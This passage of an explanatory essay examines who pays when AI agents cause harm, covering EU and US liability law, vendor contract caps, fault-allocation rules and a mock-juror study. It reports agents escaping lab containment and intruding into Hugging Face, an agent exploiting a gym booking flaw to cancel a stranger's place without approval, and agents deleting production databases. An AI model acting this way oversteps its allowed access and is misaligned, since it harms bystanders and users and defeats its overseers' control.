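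PocketOS could not have claimed, even if it had been a European company using an agent released after the cut-off date. It isn't a natural person and its database served a business, and either fact alone rules out a claim. The other people affected by the deletion would do no better, and the results for a freelancer are rather odd.

| Claimant | Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Booking database and repair work | No | It is a company, and the data served a business |
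| Car rental owner trading as an individual | Customer records | No | The owner is a natural person, but the data served a business |
| Driver delayed at the counter | An hour, perhaps a taxi fare | No | The loss is purely financial |
| Freelancer | Files used for both work and private life | No | Any professional use excludes data |
| Freelancer | Laptop used for both, if the agent ruins it | Yes | The law excludes only property used exclusively for work |
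| Retired teacher | Family photographs | Yes, unless she can restore them free | The data were private |

The directive therefore offers strong protection against losses that agents have rarely caused so far. Wiped company databases, unwanted purchases and the Australian gym customer's lost place in a class all fall outside it. The directive should matter more as agents begin to control heating, medical equipment and other things that can injure people. In the meantime, a business that an agent harms has to rely on its contracts or on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The directive leaves both routes open.

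### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second European law would have helped businesses more. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made fault-based claims over AI under national law easier to prove, for people and companies alike and for any type of damage. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

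In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, said that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. But the Act works mainly through duties and fines, which don't compensate victims.

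Van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover testing and development. This would fill a gap in the Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer avoids liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The developer of an experimental agent that breaks out of a laboratory may well be able to use this defence. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed calls for legislation to recent incidents, including some during testing. According to Stanciuc, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

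### Strict liability in the United States

Anat Lior thinks frontier AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. Ryan Calo doubts that American courts would hold AI makers strictly liable, but this is a prediction about judges and doesn't conflict with Lior's view of who should be responsible. A court could still hold a developer liable for negligence. In Axios' account of Calo's position, plaintiffs would have to show that the company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo expects such claims to push developers towards better controls, as they have in computer security.

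The choice of rule matters most when the developer was careful. If a thoroughly tested agent destroys a stranger's data, the stranger could recover from the developer only under strict liability. Even strict liability might not help a victim whose loss was purely financial, since American product liability law generally leaves such losses to contract law.

A Florida lawsuit may soon test Calo's prediction. In June 2026, the state sued OpenAI and Altman over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists strict liability among the claims, alongside negligence and public nuisance. The case concerns a chatbot's conversations rather than an agent's actions, but a ruling that ChatGPT is a product would probably also help people harmed by agents.

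Two bills in Congress would change developers' liability in opposite ways. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act, from September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over harm they cause. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some civil claims over professionals' use of AI if they published enough information about their models. Axios describes the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, as the main federal AI law so far. The current dispute over whether technology companies owe users a "duty of care" mostly concerns children online. The lawyer Ryan Clarkson, who has sued several AI companies, told Axios that Washington was in complete gridlock and that existing consumer protection and product liability law could address much of the problem. California's AB 316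 stops developers from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense, but doesn't make them strictly liable.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion into Hugging Face in July and other alleged incidents. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, removed protections during experiments, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its testing and obstructed the state's investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California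 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community or many people share. Neither claim resembles strict product liability, and much of the complaint is about what OpenAI allegedly knew and concealed.

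Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. They could be far larger if the court counted a separate violation for every customer who saw a misleading statement.

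The victims may not receive much. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants to restore money that people and organisations lost. Xinhua describes the request more narrowly, as the return of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained. On that reading, Hugging Face couldn't recover what it spent investigating the intrusion, because OpenAI never received that money.

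The complaint argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. In Calabresi's terms, California treats OpenAI as the party that could have avoided the harm most cheaply, since improving one laboratory's containment should cost less than strengthening the defences of every computer on the internet. The argument is strong for experiments, where the developer controls the model and its surroundings, but weaker when a customer chose the agent's task and supplied the credentials.

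OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, and he pointed to technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying similar behaviour. His reply could help or hurt OpenAI's defence, because a problem shared by every laboratory may mean that no reasonable precaution would have prevented the intrusion, or that the whole industry has been careless. American courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they don't have to accept it as sufficient.

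The complaint also calls OpenAI's models unpredictable and the attack "entirely foreseeable". Whether both claims can succeed depends on how specifically a developer must be able to foresee the harm. AB 316 raises the same difficulty.

### Whether strict liability would deter useful products

Opponents of strict liability worry that developers would withdraw useful agents or never release them. Suppose customers value an agent at $300 a year and it costs $200 to provide. If it also causes $50 of expected harm to outsiders, a developer that has to pay for the harm can still charge $250 and find buyers. If the expected harm is $150, the developer would need to charge $350 and will withdraw the agent, which is the right result because the agent costs society $350 a year and is worth only $300.

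The worry is stronger when outsiders also benefit. Suppose the same agent repairs faults in free software, and the repairs are worth $100 a year to people who never pay for them. The total benefit is then $400 and the total cost is $350, but the developer still can't charge more than $300, so it withdraws the agent. Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence relies partly on these benefits to outsiders. Under negligence, a careful developer would owe nothing and keep selling. Society would be $50 better off, but outsiders as a group would be $50 worse off, and the person whose data the agent destroyed might never have used the free software.

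Nobody has measured how large these outside benefits are for agents. Interface found no conclusive evidence from self-driving vehicles that stricter liability stifles innovation. It notes that some scholars expect smaller firms to suffer most, and that liability might also encourage research into safety features. The EU's legislators expected the revised directive to encourage the uptake of AI, though this was more a hope than a finding. Presumably they thought people would be readier to try a product if someone would compensate them when it fails. The directive also reduces the burden on developers by allowing a defence for undiscoverable defects and covering only a narrow list of losses.

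*AI and Liability* (2026), by the security researcher Bruce Schneier, discusses a German ruling that made Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Schneier concedes that liability could rule out many current uses of agents. But if liability forced Google to keep improving its summaries until harmful errors were exceedingly rare, he thinks that would be good for both users and the people the summaries describe.

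A legislature could also make developers strictly liable only for harm to third parties. A stranger whose data an agent deletes had no say in the product's price or safeguards, so making the developer pay gives it a reason to consider harm it would otherwise ignore. A business customer can influence both, at least if it has enough information to compare products and enough bargaining power to ask for better terms.

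## The case for leaving the loss to contracts and users

A business that buys an agent already has an agreement with the company that sells it, and on the third view, the law should mostly enforce that agreement. The argument is that the customer, unlike the developer, can tell whether a folder holds old drafts or the only copy of a firm's accounts. The customer also decides how much freedom the agent gets.

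Suppose a developer has two customers, a hobbyist whose files are worth $200 and a clinic whose records are worth $2 million. The agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of destroying either customer's data, so the expected annual loss is 20 cents for the hobbyist and $2,000 for the clinic. If the developer had to cover both losses and charged one price, it would add about $1,000 to each customer's annual bill. The hobbyist would leave, and the clinic would then have to pay the full $2,000. If customers bear their own losses, the hobbyist keeps a cheap agent, and the clinic can choose between better backups, insurance and a contract that offers more protection.

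Contract law has used similar reasoning since *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A carrier was slow to deliver a mill's broken crankshaft to the firm making a new one, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect the mill would have to stop. This rule gives customers with unusually high stakes a reason to disclose them and pay for extra care.

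Contracts can also spare courts some guesswork by fixing in advance how a loss is split, so that each side can set its prices and buy insurance accordingly. In a lawsuit over the PocketOS deletion, a judge would have to weigh a stray token against a missing undo period and failed guardrails. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Anysphere's terms for Cursor both state that the company would not offer the service without limits on its liability. Outsiders can't check this, but it is plausible for a $20-a-month subscription, because paying for one $100,000 database would use up a year's fees from more than 400 customers.

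### How agent contracts move losses

An "as is" clause means the seller makes no promise about how well the product works. If the agent makes a mistake, the customer can rarely show that the seller broke the contract. Anthropic, OpenAI and Anysphere all use such clauses. However, in the May 2025 version of its agreement with businesses, OpenAI does promise that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. That might help a customer whose agent skipped an approval step described in the documentation.

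Other clauses make the customer responsible for checking the agent's work. Individual subscribers to Claude accept responsibility for everything the agent does on their behalf, and Anthropic tells them not to rely on the agent's actions without independently confirming that they are accurate. That advice is sensible for a written answer, but users can confirm a deletion only after it has happened. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern business use, leave the customer to judge when a person should review the output.

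A clause on agents in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) makes users responsible for what their agents do and share. It requires them to provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing actions. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the clause to 30 September 2026. The clause is an awkward fit for the product, because a user who reviewed every action would lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

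The remaining clauses limit compensation. Exclusions rule out whole kinds of loss, usually lost profits and other indirect losses, and a liability cap sets a maximum for the rest. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, contain both.

| Standard terms | Cap on the seller's liability | Excluded losses | What the customer accepts |
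|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, individuals (October 2025) | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | All damages, direct or indirect, as far as the law allows | Responsibility for all of the agent's actions |
| Anthropic, businesses (November 2026) | 12 months' fees | Indirect losses, including profits and data | Duty to judge whether outputs are suitable and need human review |
| OpenAI, individuals (January 2026) | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Indirect losses, including profits and data | Duty to evaluate outputs; responsibility for agents under the service terms |
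| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Indirect losses, including profits, with some exceptions | Sole responsibility for how it uses outputs |
| Anysphere, Cursor (September 2026) | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Indirect losses, including profits | All risks of code that runs without review |

A freelance translator, say, has paid $20 a month for a year to use an agent. One afternoon it deletes her archive and the backup attached to it. Recreating the files costs $40,000, and she loses $10,000 in profit while she does so. Even if she proves that the seller was careless, the most she can recover under a typical consumer contract is

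*R* = min(*L* − *E*, max(*F*, $100)),

where *L* is her loss, *E* is the part of it that the contract excludes, and *F* is what she paid in the period that sets the cap.

Under Cursor's terms, *F* is $120. The contract excludes her lost profit, which leaves $40,000, but the cap limits her recovery to $120, about a quarter of one per cent of her total loss. Under OpenAI's terms for individuals, *F* is $240. Those terms also exclude lost data, so she might recover nothing. She could argue, however, that the exclusion covers only indirect losses and that the cost of recreating her files is direct. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude direct losses too, and would limit her to $120 if a court refused to enforce that exclusion. To raise a six-month cap to $50,000, she would need to pay more than $8,300 a month.

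The cap could still be a good bargain for her. If the chance of such a deletion is 1 in 1,000 a year, her expected loss is $50, and a seller that covered it in full would have to charge her at least that much more. A separate backup might cost $20 a year and cut the loss to $1,000, for a total expected cost of $21. She would then be better off accepting the cap and buying the backup. But she has to know that the backup attached to her archive won't survive the deletion and that she needs a separate one.

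Claims by outsiders depend on a different clause, the indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses from such claims. Anthropic and OpenAI both indemnify business customers, but only against claims that the service infringed intellectual property. If an agent emails a client's medical records to the wrong address and the client sues, the business using the agent pays.

Some users must also indemnify the AI company. Anthropic's individual subscribers promise to cover its losses from their use of the service or from the agent's actions, whereas OpenAI asks for a similar promise only from businesses. Anthropic's consumer terms cap the company's liability but not the subscriber's. Under those terms, a subscriber who could recover at most $120 from Anthropic might owe it far more if a stranger sued the company over something the agent did. A court might well refuse to enforce that obligation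 against an ordinary consumer.

The law sets some limits on these contracts. California law governs most of them for American customers, and it doesn't let a company exclude liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. The EU's product liability rules also override contract terms where they apply. Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* quotes Mark Khater, who heads a strategy centre at the University of Cambridge, as expecting future lawsuits to depend on what the provider knew about its system's limitations, and when. A customer who could show that a seller had hidden a specific known fault would be in a much stronger position than the standard terms suggest. Courts have not yet tested these terms in a case about an agent's failure.

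### What businesses can negotiate

The law firm Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (February 2026) found that customers often bear the risk of what their agents do unless they negotiate heavily, and may bear all of it even if they set the agent up correctly. Standard exclusions protect the supplier from liability for the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause, such as a deleted database or the profit lost on a mispriced product. Many contracts also give the customer no right to see logs, suspend the agent or get the supplier's help with an investigation. The customer may then have to justify an action to a regulator without being able to reconstruct it.

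This is a law firm's impression of the market, not a count of contracts, and law firms earn money by negotiating such terms. But the published terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Anysphere support it.

Clifford Chance accepts that customers often have to choose between a lower price and a fairer split of liability. A customer that spends heavily on agents may be able to negotiate higher liability caps, wider indemnities, and warranties written for AI. Buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not, although the firm expects suppliers to offer better terms over time, as they did with earlier cloud software. In the meantime, it advises customers with weak contracts to limit what their agents can do. Supporters of the contract view would hope for roughly this response, since the party bearing the risk has a reason to reduce it.

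Khater told Barry that even large financial institutions, which have the bargaining power to demand an accuracy warranty, a partial indemnity for losses from serious errors, and disclosure of known problems, mostly don't. Perhaps the banks have decided that the protection isn't worth its price. But Kevin Williams, who runs the consultancy Ascend AI Labs, sees companies give AI tools to hundreds of employees after about as much scrutiny as they would give a newsletter subscription. If Williams is right, the terms are weak evidence of which risks customers were willing to accept, because many customers never considered those risks.

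Businesses may also accept software vendors' terms out of habit. Jason Barnwell, chief legal officer of the contract software company Agiloft, told Barry that businesses have accepted the same basic terms for decades.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev came close to defending the contract view when he discussed his own loss. He founded DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the agent had destroyed the live course platform, including a database with years of course data.

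Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that the agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a "state file" listing those it manages. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed laptops and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform started from an empty list and began to build everything again.

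Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across, and the agent unpacked it into its working folder, so Terraform's list now described the live platform. The agent then proposed finishing the job with a single command that would destroy everything on the list. Grigorev thought the command would delete only the duplicates and let the agent go ahead.

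The command deleted the platform, two and a half years of students' homework and projects, and the automatic backups. Grigorev upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS found a copy of the database that he couldn't see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

"This incident was my fault," he wrote. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he had been running the agent with its permission checks off but had told it not to touch production. He still didn't blame Claude and didn't want to go back to doing the work by hand. The failure was not quite unsupervised, because he saw the final command coming and could have stopped it, though he misunderstood what it would do.

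Grigorev paid for the support plan and spent a night and a day on the recovery. His students could not use the platform for about a day, while some of them were working through the final modules of a course. Neither of his accounts of the incident mentions any payment from Anthropic, whose standard terms would have capped a payment at six or 12 months' fees.

His next steps support the contract view, because a judge would have found it hard to decide for him which precautions were worth the work. He set up backups that don't depend on the database, tested them, and turned on protection against deletion. He also put the new site in a separate Terraform project. But he told Rootly that he decided against separate AWS accounts for testing and production because the extra work wasn't worthwhile for one person.

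The case also shows a weakness in the view. Grigorev teaches Terraform, yet he hadn't known that deleting a managed database on AWS could also delete its automatic backups. He knew what his data was worth but still misjudged the risk to it, and a less expert customer would probably do worse. AWS knew how its backups worked and could have kept a visible copy for a few days after any deletion, much as Railway later did for PocketOS.

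### Consumers who cannot negotiate

An individual can accept the standard terms or go without the product. This might not matter if sellers competed on their liability caps, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Anysphere all cap their liability to individuals at between six and 12 months' fees, with the same $100 minimum, and none offers a higher cap at a higher price. The contract view holds that customers accept risk in exchange for a cheaper service, but in practice a consumer can't pay more for greater protection.

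Consumers also have few ways to enforce the rights they keep. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to private arbitration and bar class actions, in which many people with small claims share the cost of one case. A user can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, or take an individual claim to small claims court. Few people will do either over a claim worth at most $240.

A more ordinary loss is a purchase the buyer didn't want. If a man asks his agent for a printer under $100 and it orders one for $900, OpenAI's terms make him responsible for the transaction. They tell him to monitor his accounts and to raise any error promptly with his bank or payment provider. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections at that point murky. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) lists the user, the developer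 and the company running the platform among those who might be held responsible for the payment. Payment rules mostly assign that responsibility to the user.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act applies if a consumer paid by debit card or bank transfer. When someone uses a lost or stolen card, the Act normally limits the consumer's loss to $50 if he reports the missing card within two business days of finding out. After that the loss can reach $500, or more if he ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days. These limits cover only unauthorised payments, meaning payments that another person made without actual authority and that gave the consumer no benefit. If the consumer gave someone the card or login, that person's payments don't count as unauthorised until he tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. This is true even if the person spent more than the consumer had allowed.

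Congress passed the Act in 1978, and an agent is not a person, so a court could read these words in more than one way. Still, a buyer who gives his card details to an agent looks much like one who lends his card to a relative, and he would probably have to bear the $900. He would have a better case if a criminal stole the details from the agent, because he never gave them to the criminal. If a fraudulent website tricked the agent into paying, the bank might compare him to someone who fell for a scam and sent the money himself, and the Act generally doesn't cover such payments.

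For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act limits the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. Under the Act, apparent authority is enough to make a payment authorised, and a shop that receives correct details from the buyer's own agent has little reason to doubt them. The buyer can also dispute a charge in writing within 60 days of the statement if the goods never arrived or were not what the shop had agreed to deliver. This doesn't help a buyer whose $900 printer arrives exactly as ordered, and his best hope may be the shop's returns policy. A buyer in the European Union can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason.

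A consumer can't sign away his rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so OpenAI's clause doesn't reduce them. But the Act mainly protects people against thieves, and offers little to someone whose own agent made a mistake. The developer can therefore refer the buyer to his bank, which can reply that he authorised the payment.

### The stranger on the waiting list

The Australian booking case involved a person who had signed nothing. A man named Andrew used OpenClaw, a free open-source agent, to book gym classes. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent found a flaw that let it book classes months beyond the system's normal limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and, according to Axios, asked the agent to move him up. In the report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, which Schneier quotes in *AI Genie in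 the Wild*, he asked only whether this was possible. The agent replied that the booking system had no checks on cancelling other people's reservations, and that it had tested this on the person in first place.

The stranger seems to have lost a place at the front of the queue, not a confirmed place in the class. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, adds that Andrew hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't reverse it (ASD, 2026).

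Terms like OpenAI's would make Andrew responsible for what his agent did, but only as between him and the developer. The stranger would need a separate claim, perhaps in negligence, and a court might not recognise a lost place in a queue as a loss.

A bargain between a user and a developer can also make outsiders worse off. Suppose a safeguard would cost $10 a year per user, and would prevent $2 of expected harm to the user and $30 of expected harm to strangers. The safeguard is worth having, because it prevents $32 of expected harm for $10. But the user and the developer would both rather do without it, because it costs them $10 and saves them $2. Even if they are well informed and negotiate carefully, they will leave it out unless the law makes one of them pay for harm to strangers.

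A supporter of the contract view can accept this and apply the view only to people who have agreed to the terms, leaving everyone else to negligence law or strict liability. The view would still govern most of the losses that PocketOS and Grigorev suffered, though not the inconvenience to the drivers who came to collect their cars. The stranger removed from the gym waitlist would still not know whom to sue. Andrew set the task, other people built the agent and its underlying model, and the gym relied on booking software. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* points out that this software never checked whether a cancelled booking belonged to the person cancelling it. That check would probably have cost very little to add, so the stranger's strongest claim may be against the gym or its software supplier, though the damages would barely cover the filing fee.

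## How the bill is divided when several parties are at fault or one cannot pay

More than one party contributed to most of the losses described so far. If a court found PocketOS careless with its token and Railway careless about the missing undo period, it would have to assign each a percentage of the fault, then apply a rule that converts those percentages into damages. The rules differ among American states, so with the same percentages a victim can recover nearly the whole loss or nothing, depending on the state.

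### From shares of fault to shares of the loss

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked mock jurors about a case of this kind. The owner of an online electronics shop manages a web server that he shares with a neighbour who runs a restaurant. The shop owner doesn't label the files and ignores two emails recommending a free backup. The neighbour gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning the shop's data. The agent finds the server full, assumes that order records more than a week old no longer matter, and deletes them without asking. Most of them belong to the shop, whose owner loses $100,000 in profits and reconstruction costs. He sues the neighbour and the AI company that developed and deployed the agent.

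Suppose a jury assigns 10% of the fault to the shop owner, 20% to the AI company and 70% to the neighbour. Under comparative negligence, the court subtracts the victim's share, so the shop owner can recover up to $90,000. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, which Maryland's highest court declined to abandon in 2013, a victim with any fault recovers nothing. A common compromise bars the claim only when the victim's fault reaches 50% or 51%.

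How much of the $90,000 each defendant can owe depends on the liability rule. Under proportionate liability, the AI company owes $20,000 and the neighbour $70,000. Under joint and several liability, the shop owner can collect the whole $90,000 from either of them. If he collects it from the AI company, the company can ask the neighbour for $70,000, but it bears the risk that the neighbour can't pay. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant who bears most of the fault.

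These differences matter little when everyone can pay. The table shows what the shop owner would receive under comparative negligence if the neighbour had no money.

| Fault of shop owner / AI company / neighbour | Proportionate liability | Joint and several liability | Joint and several liability only from 51% fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% / 70% | $20,000 | $90,000 | $20,000 |
| 10% / 60% / 30% | $60,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
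| 60% / 10% / 30% | $10,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |

Contributory negligence would reduce every figure to zero, and a 50% bar would do the same to the bottom row.

Joint and several liability can look harsh. If the victim were blameless and the AI company had 1% of the fault, the company could still owe the full $100,000. The usual defence is that someone has to bear the loss when the neighbour can't pay, and that it should be the company whose carelessness helped cause the harm rather than the victim. This defence weakens as the victim's share of the fault grows, and the victims of agents have often been careless themselves. In a state with contributory negligence, the stray token alone might have barred any negligence claim by PocketOS against Railway.

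### Where jurors put the agent's share

An agent can't owe damages, but jurors may still blame it. Nguyen and colleagues studied who takes on that blame when the law doesn't allow the agent to be blamed. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, a website that pays study participants. They taught participants to count an act as fault only if it showed a lack of care, if the harm would probably not have happened without it, and if harm of that kind was foreseeable.

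Each participant judged two of four cases, each involving a $100,000 loss. One was the deletion of the shop's records. In the other three, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, a man with a kidney condition added fasting to an AI system's diet plan and was hospitalized, and an AI system revealed a novelist's unpublished manuscript.

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the AI company, the user and the AI system. They then learned that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. In the last phase, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and gave a final answer while a calculator showed what each defendant might owe.

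About 36% of participants gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. They did so in 37% of judgements about the deleted records and 40% of those about the manuscript, but much less often in the two cases where the AI system had not clearly contributed to the harm. One participant assigned 65% of the fault to the agent that deleted the records because it hadn't checked with anyone first. Participants who thought AI systems had more of a mind were barely more likely to blame them.

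Nguyen and colleagues used two measures of how this blame shifted, which they illustrate with three participants who judged the manuscript case. In the first phase, all three assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the AI company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system.

The absolute measure assumes that the AI company should answer for everything its system did, so the company's share should rise to 55%, with the victim still at 10% and the user at 35%. One participant gave this answer. Another assigned 47% to the company, 12% to the victim and 41% to the user, so 8 of the company's points had "leaked", 2 to the victim and 6 to the user.

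That participant might only have scaled up the three remaining shares until they came to 100%, since dividing 10, 40 and 35 by 0.85 gives about 12, 47 and 41. The proportional measure treats such scaling as neutral and counts only movement beyond it. The remaining participant answered 25%, 30% and 45%. By the absolute measure, 25 points had leaked. By the proportional measure, the figure was about 17, of which 13 went to the victim and 4 to the user. If the AI system's share was *a*, and the AI company's share changed from *d*₁ to *d*₂, the two measures are

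absolute leakage = *d*₁ + *a* − *d*₂

proportional leakage = 100*d*₁ / (100 − *a*) − *d*₂.

Under that last answer, the novelist could recover at most $75,000 under comparative negligence. He could have recovered $90,000 if the AI company had taken on all of its system's share.

By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI system, or 73%. It went only to the user in 31 of those 71, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. For the proportional measure, the researchers had to leave out two judgements that had given the AI system all the fault. Blame leaked in 26 of the remaining 95, or 27%.

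The higher figure assumes that the AI company should bear its system's share. Courts do treat employers this way. In a Pennsylvania case, a court added an employee's 19% to the employer's 45%, and the total of 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. But whether an agent should count as an employee is disputed, and Nguyen and colleagues don't commit to that assumption. The lower figure doesn't depend on it and represents about 7% of all the judgements in the experiment, which suggests a real but modest problem. Some of that 7% could be participants simply changing their minds, since no comparison group answered again with the AI system still available to blame.

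### Whether jurors adjust fault to reach a result

The last phase tested whether jurors adjust their findings to avoid a result they dislike. Two thirds of the participants learned a rule with a threshold, such as the 50% bar, and the rest learned only comparative negligence and proportionate liability. Under the 50% bar, the shop owner recovers nothing if a juror assigns him half the fault, but can recover up to $51,000 if the juror assigns him 49%.

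One participant made exactly that change and repeated the earlier reasons almost word for word. Another, in the manuscript case, raised the AI company's share from 10% to 51%, just enough to make it liable for the whole award, by assuming a promise of data safety that was not in the case. Such changes were rare. Judgements crossed a threshold in 3.9% of instances where participants knew about it (10 of 258), against 2.3% in the comparison group (3 of 131). No single rule had a statistically significant effect, but together the threshold rules increased the share of judgements on the side that favours the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

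Ordinary disagreement between jurors may matter more. Participants were fairly consistent about which of two parties deserved more blame, but less so about the size of each share. When a participant rated two parties the same on causation, duty and ability to prevent the harm, the parties' shares came within 10 points of each other in only 37% of comparisons. On average, participants put 41% of the fault for the deleted records on the shop owner, which would allow him to recover about $59,000. But in 17 of the 51 judgements that tested the 50% bar on this case, participants had put his share between 50% and 70% before anyone mentioned the bar. One jury could therefore award him half his loss, and another could hear the same evidence and award him nothing.

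Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for parties who carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a harm that can't be split into separate parts. Nevada and Oregon generally use proportionate liability but already make a similar exception for the release of hazardous substances. In the manuscript case, the novelist is 25% at fault, a user who has no money is 45% at fault, and a party who can pay is 30% at fault. The change would raise the novelist's compensation from $30,000 to $75,000, but it could not restore the $15,000 he lost because blame had moved to him.

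Nguyen and colleagues infer that jurors would rarely blame a faultless company just because it can pay. For joint and several liability alone, the estimated effect was 0.6 points, but the confidence interval ran from −6.4 to 7.5, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. Participants also worked alone from a paragraph of text, without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors to persuade them. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their proposal could burden smaller AI companies and slow innovation, but they think the stronger incentive to prevent harm is worth it.

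The experiment has a more serious limit for deciding who should pay, which is that one company both developed and deployed the AI system in every case. It therefore does not show whether jurors would assign an agent's share of the blame to the small business that used it or to the company that trained the model. Nguyen and colleagues leave the division between a separate developer and deployer to contract, because both are likely to be corporations able to negotiate. But many small deployers just accept the seller's standard terms.

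### Colorado's rule on relative fault

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 requires courts to allocate fault among developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in discrimination claims. It covers "consequential" decisions, such as those about employment, that are made from 1 January 2027 and that an automated system has materially influenced. The statute doesn't create joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits, and it gives courts no new ground for assigning a share of fault to the victim.

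Suppose a warehouse firm uses an agent to screen job applicants, the agent unlawfully rejects older people, and a court awards one of them $100,000. If the developer had ignored signs of bias in its tests and the firm had ignored complaints, the court might assign 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to the firm. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to. If the firm had instead bought a shift-scheduling tool and used it to choose staff, the developer would owe nothing under this rule.

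The statute also voids contract clauses that shield either company from damages for its own part in the discrimination. So the developer could not use an indemnity to pass its $60,000 back to the firm, as it might under ordinary commercial terms. The statute makes an exception for a developer that met its statutory duties and whose customer used the system in an unintended way. Courts may have to decide whether a very low liability cap has the same effect as a forbidden indemnity.

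This partly rejects the contract view, but only for cases where the victim is usually an individual with no say in the companies' agreement. It would not have helped PocketOS or the electronics shop. But a legislature could extend the same structure to other harms if courts could find out what each company had contributed.

### Tracing fault among several agents

Dividing the bill is hard when agents from different companies work together. Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that California's AB 316 and the EU's AI Act both assume a single agent with an identifiable developer. In a newer arrangement, a coordinating agent splits a job among specialist agents that it selects as it goes. No person chose that combination of agents, and the deployer may not know which ones took part. This weakens one advantage of holding the deployer liable, which is that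 it has the records it needs to seek compensation from its suppliers.

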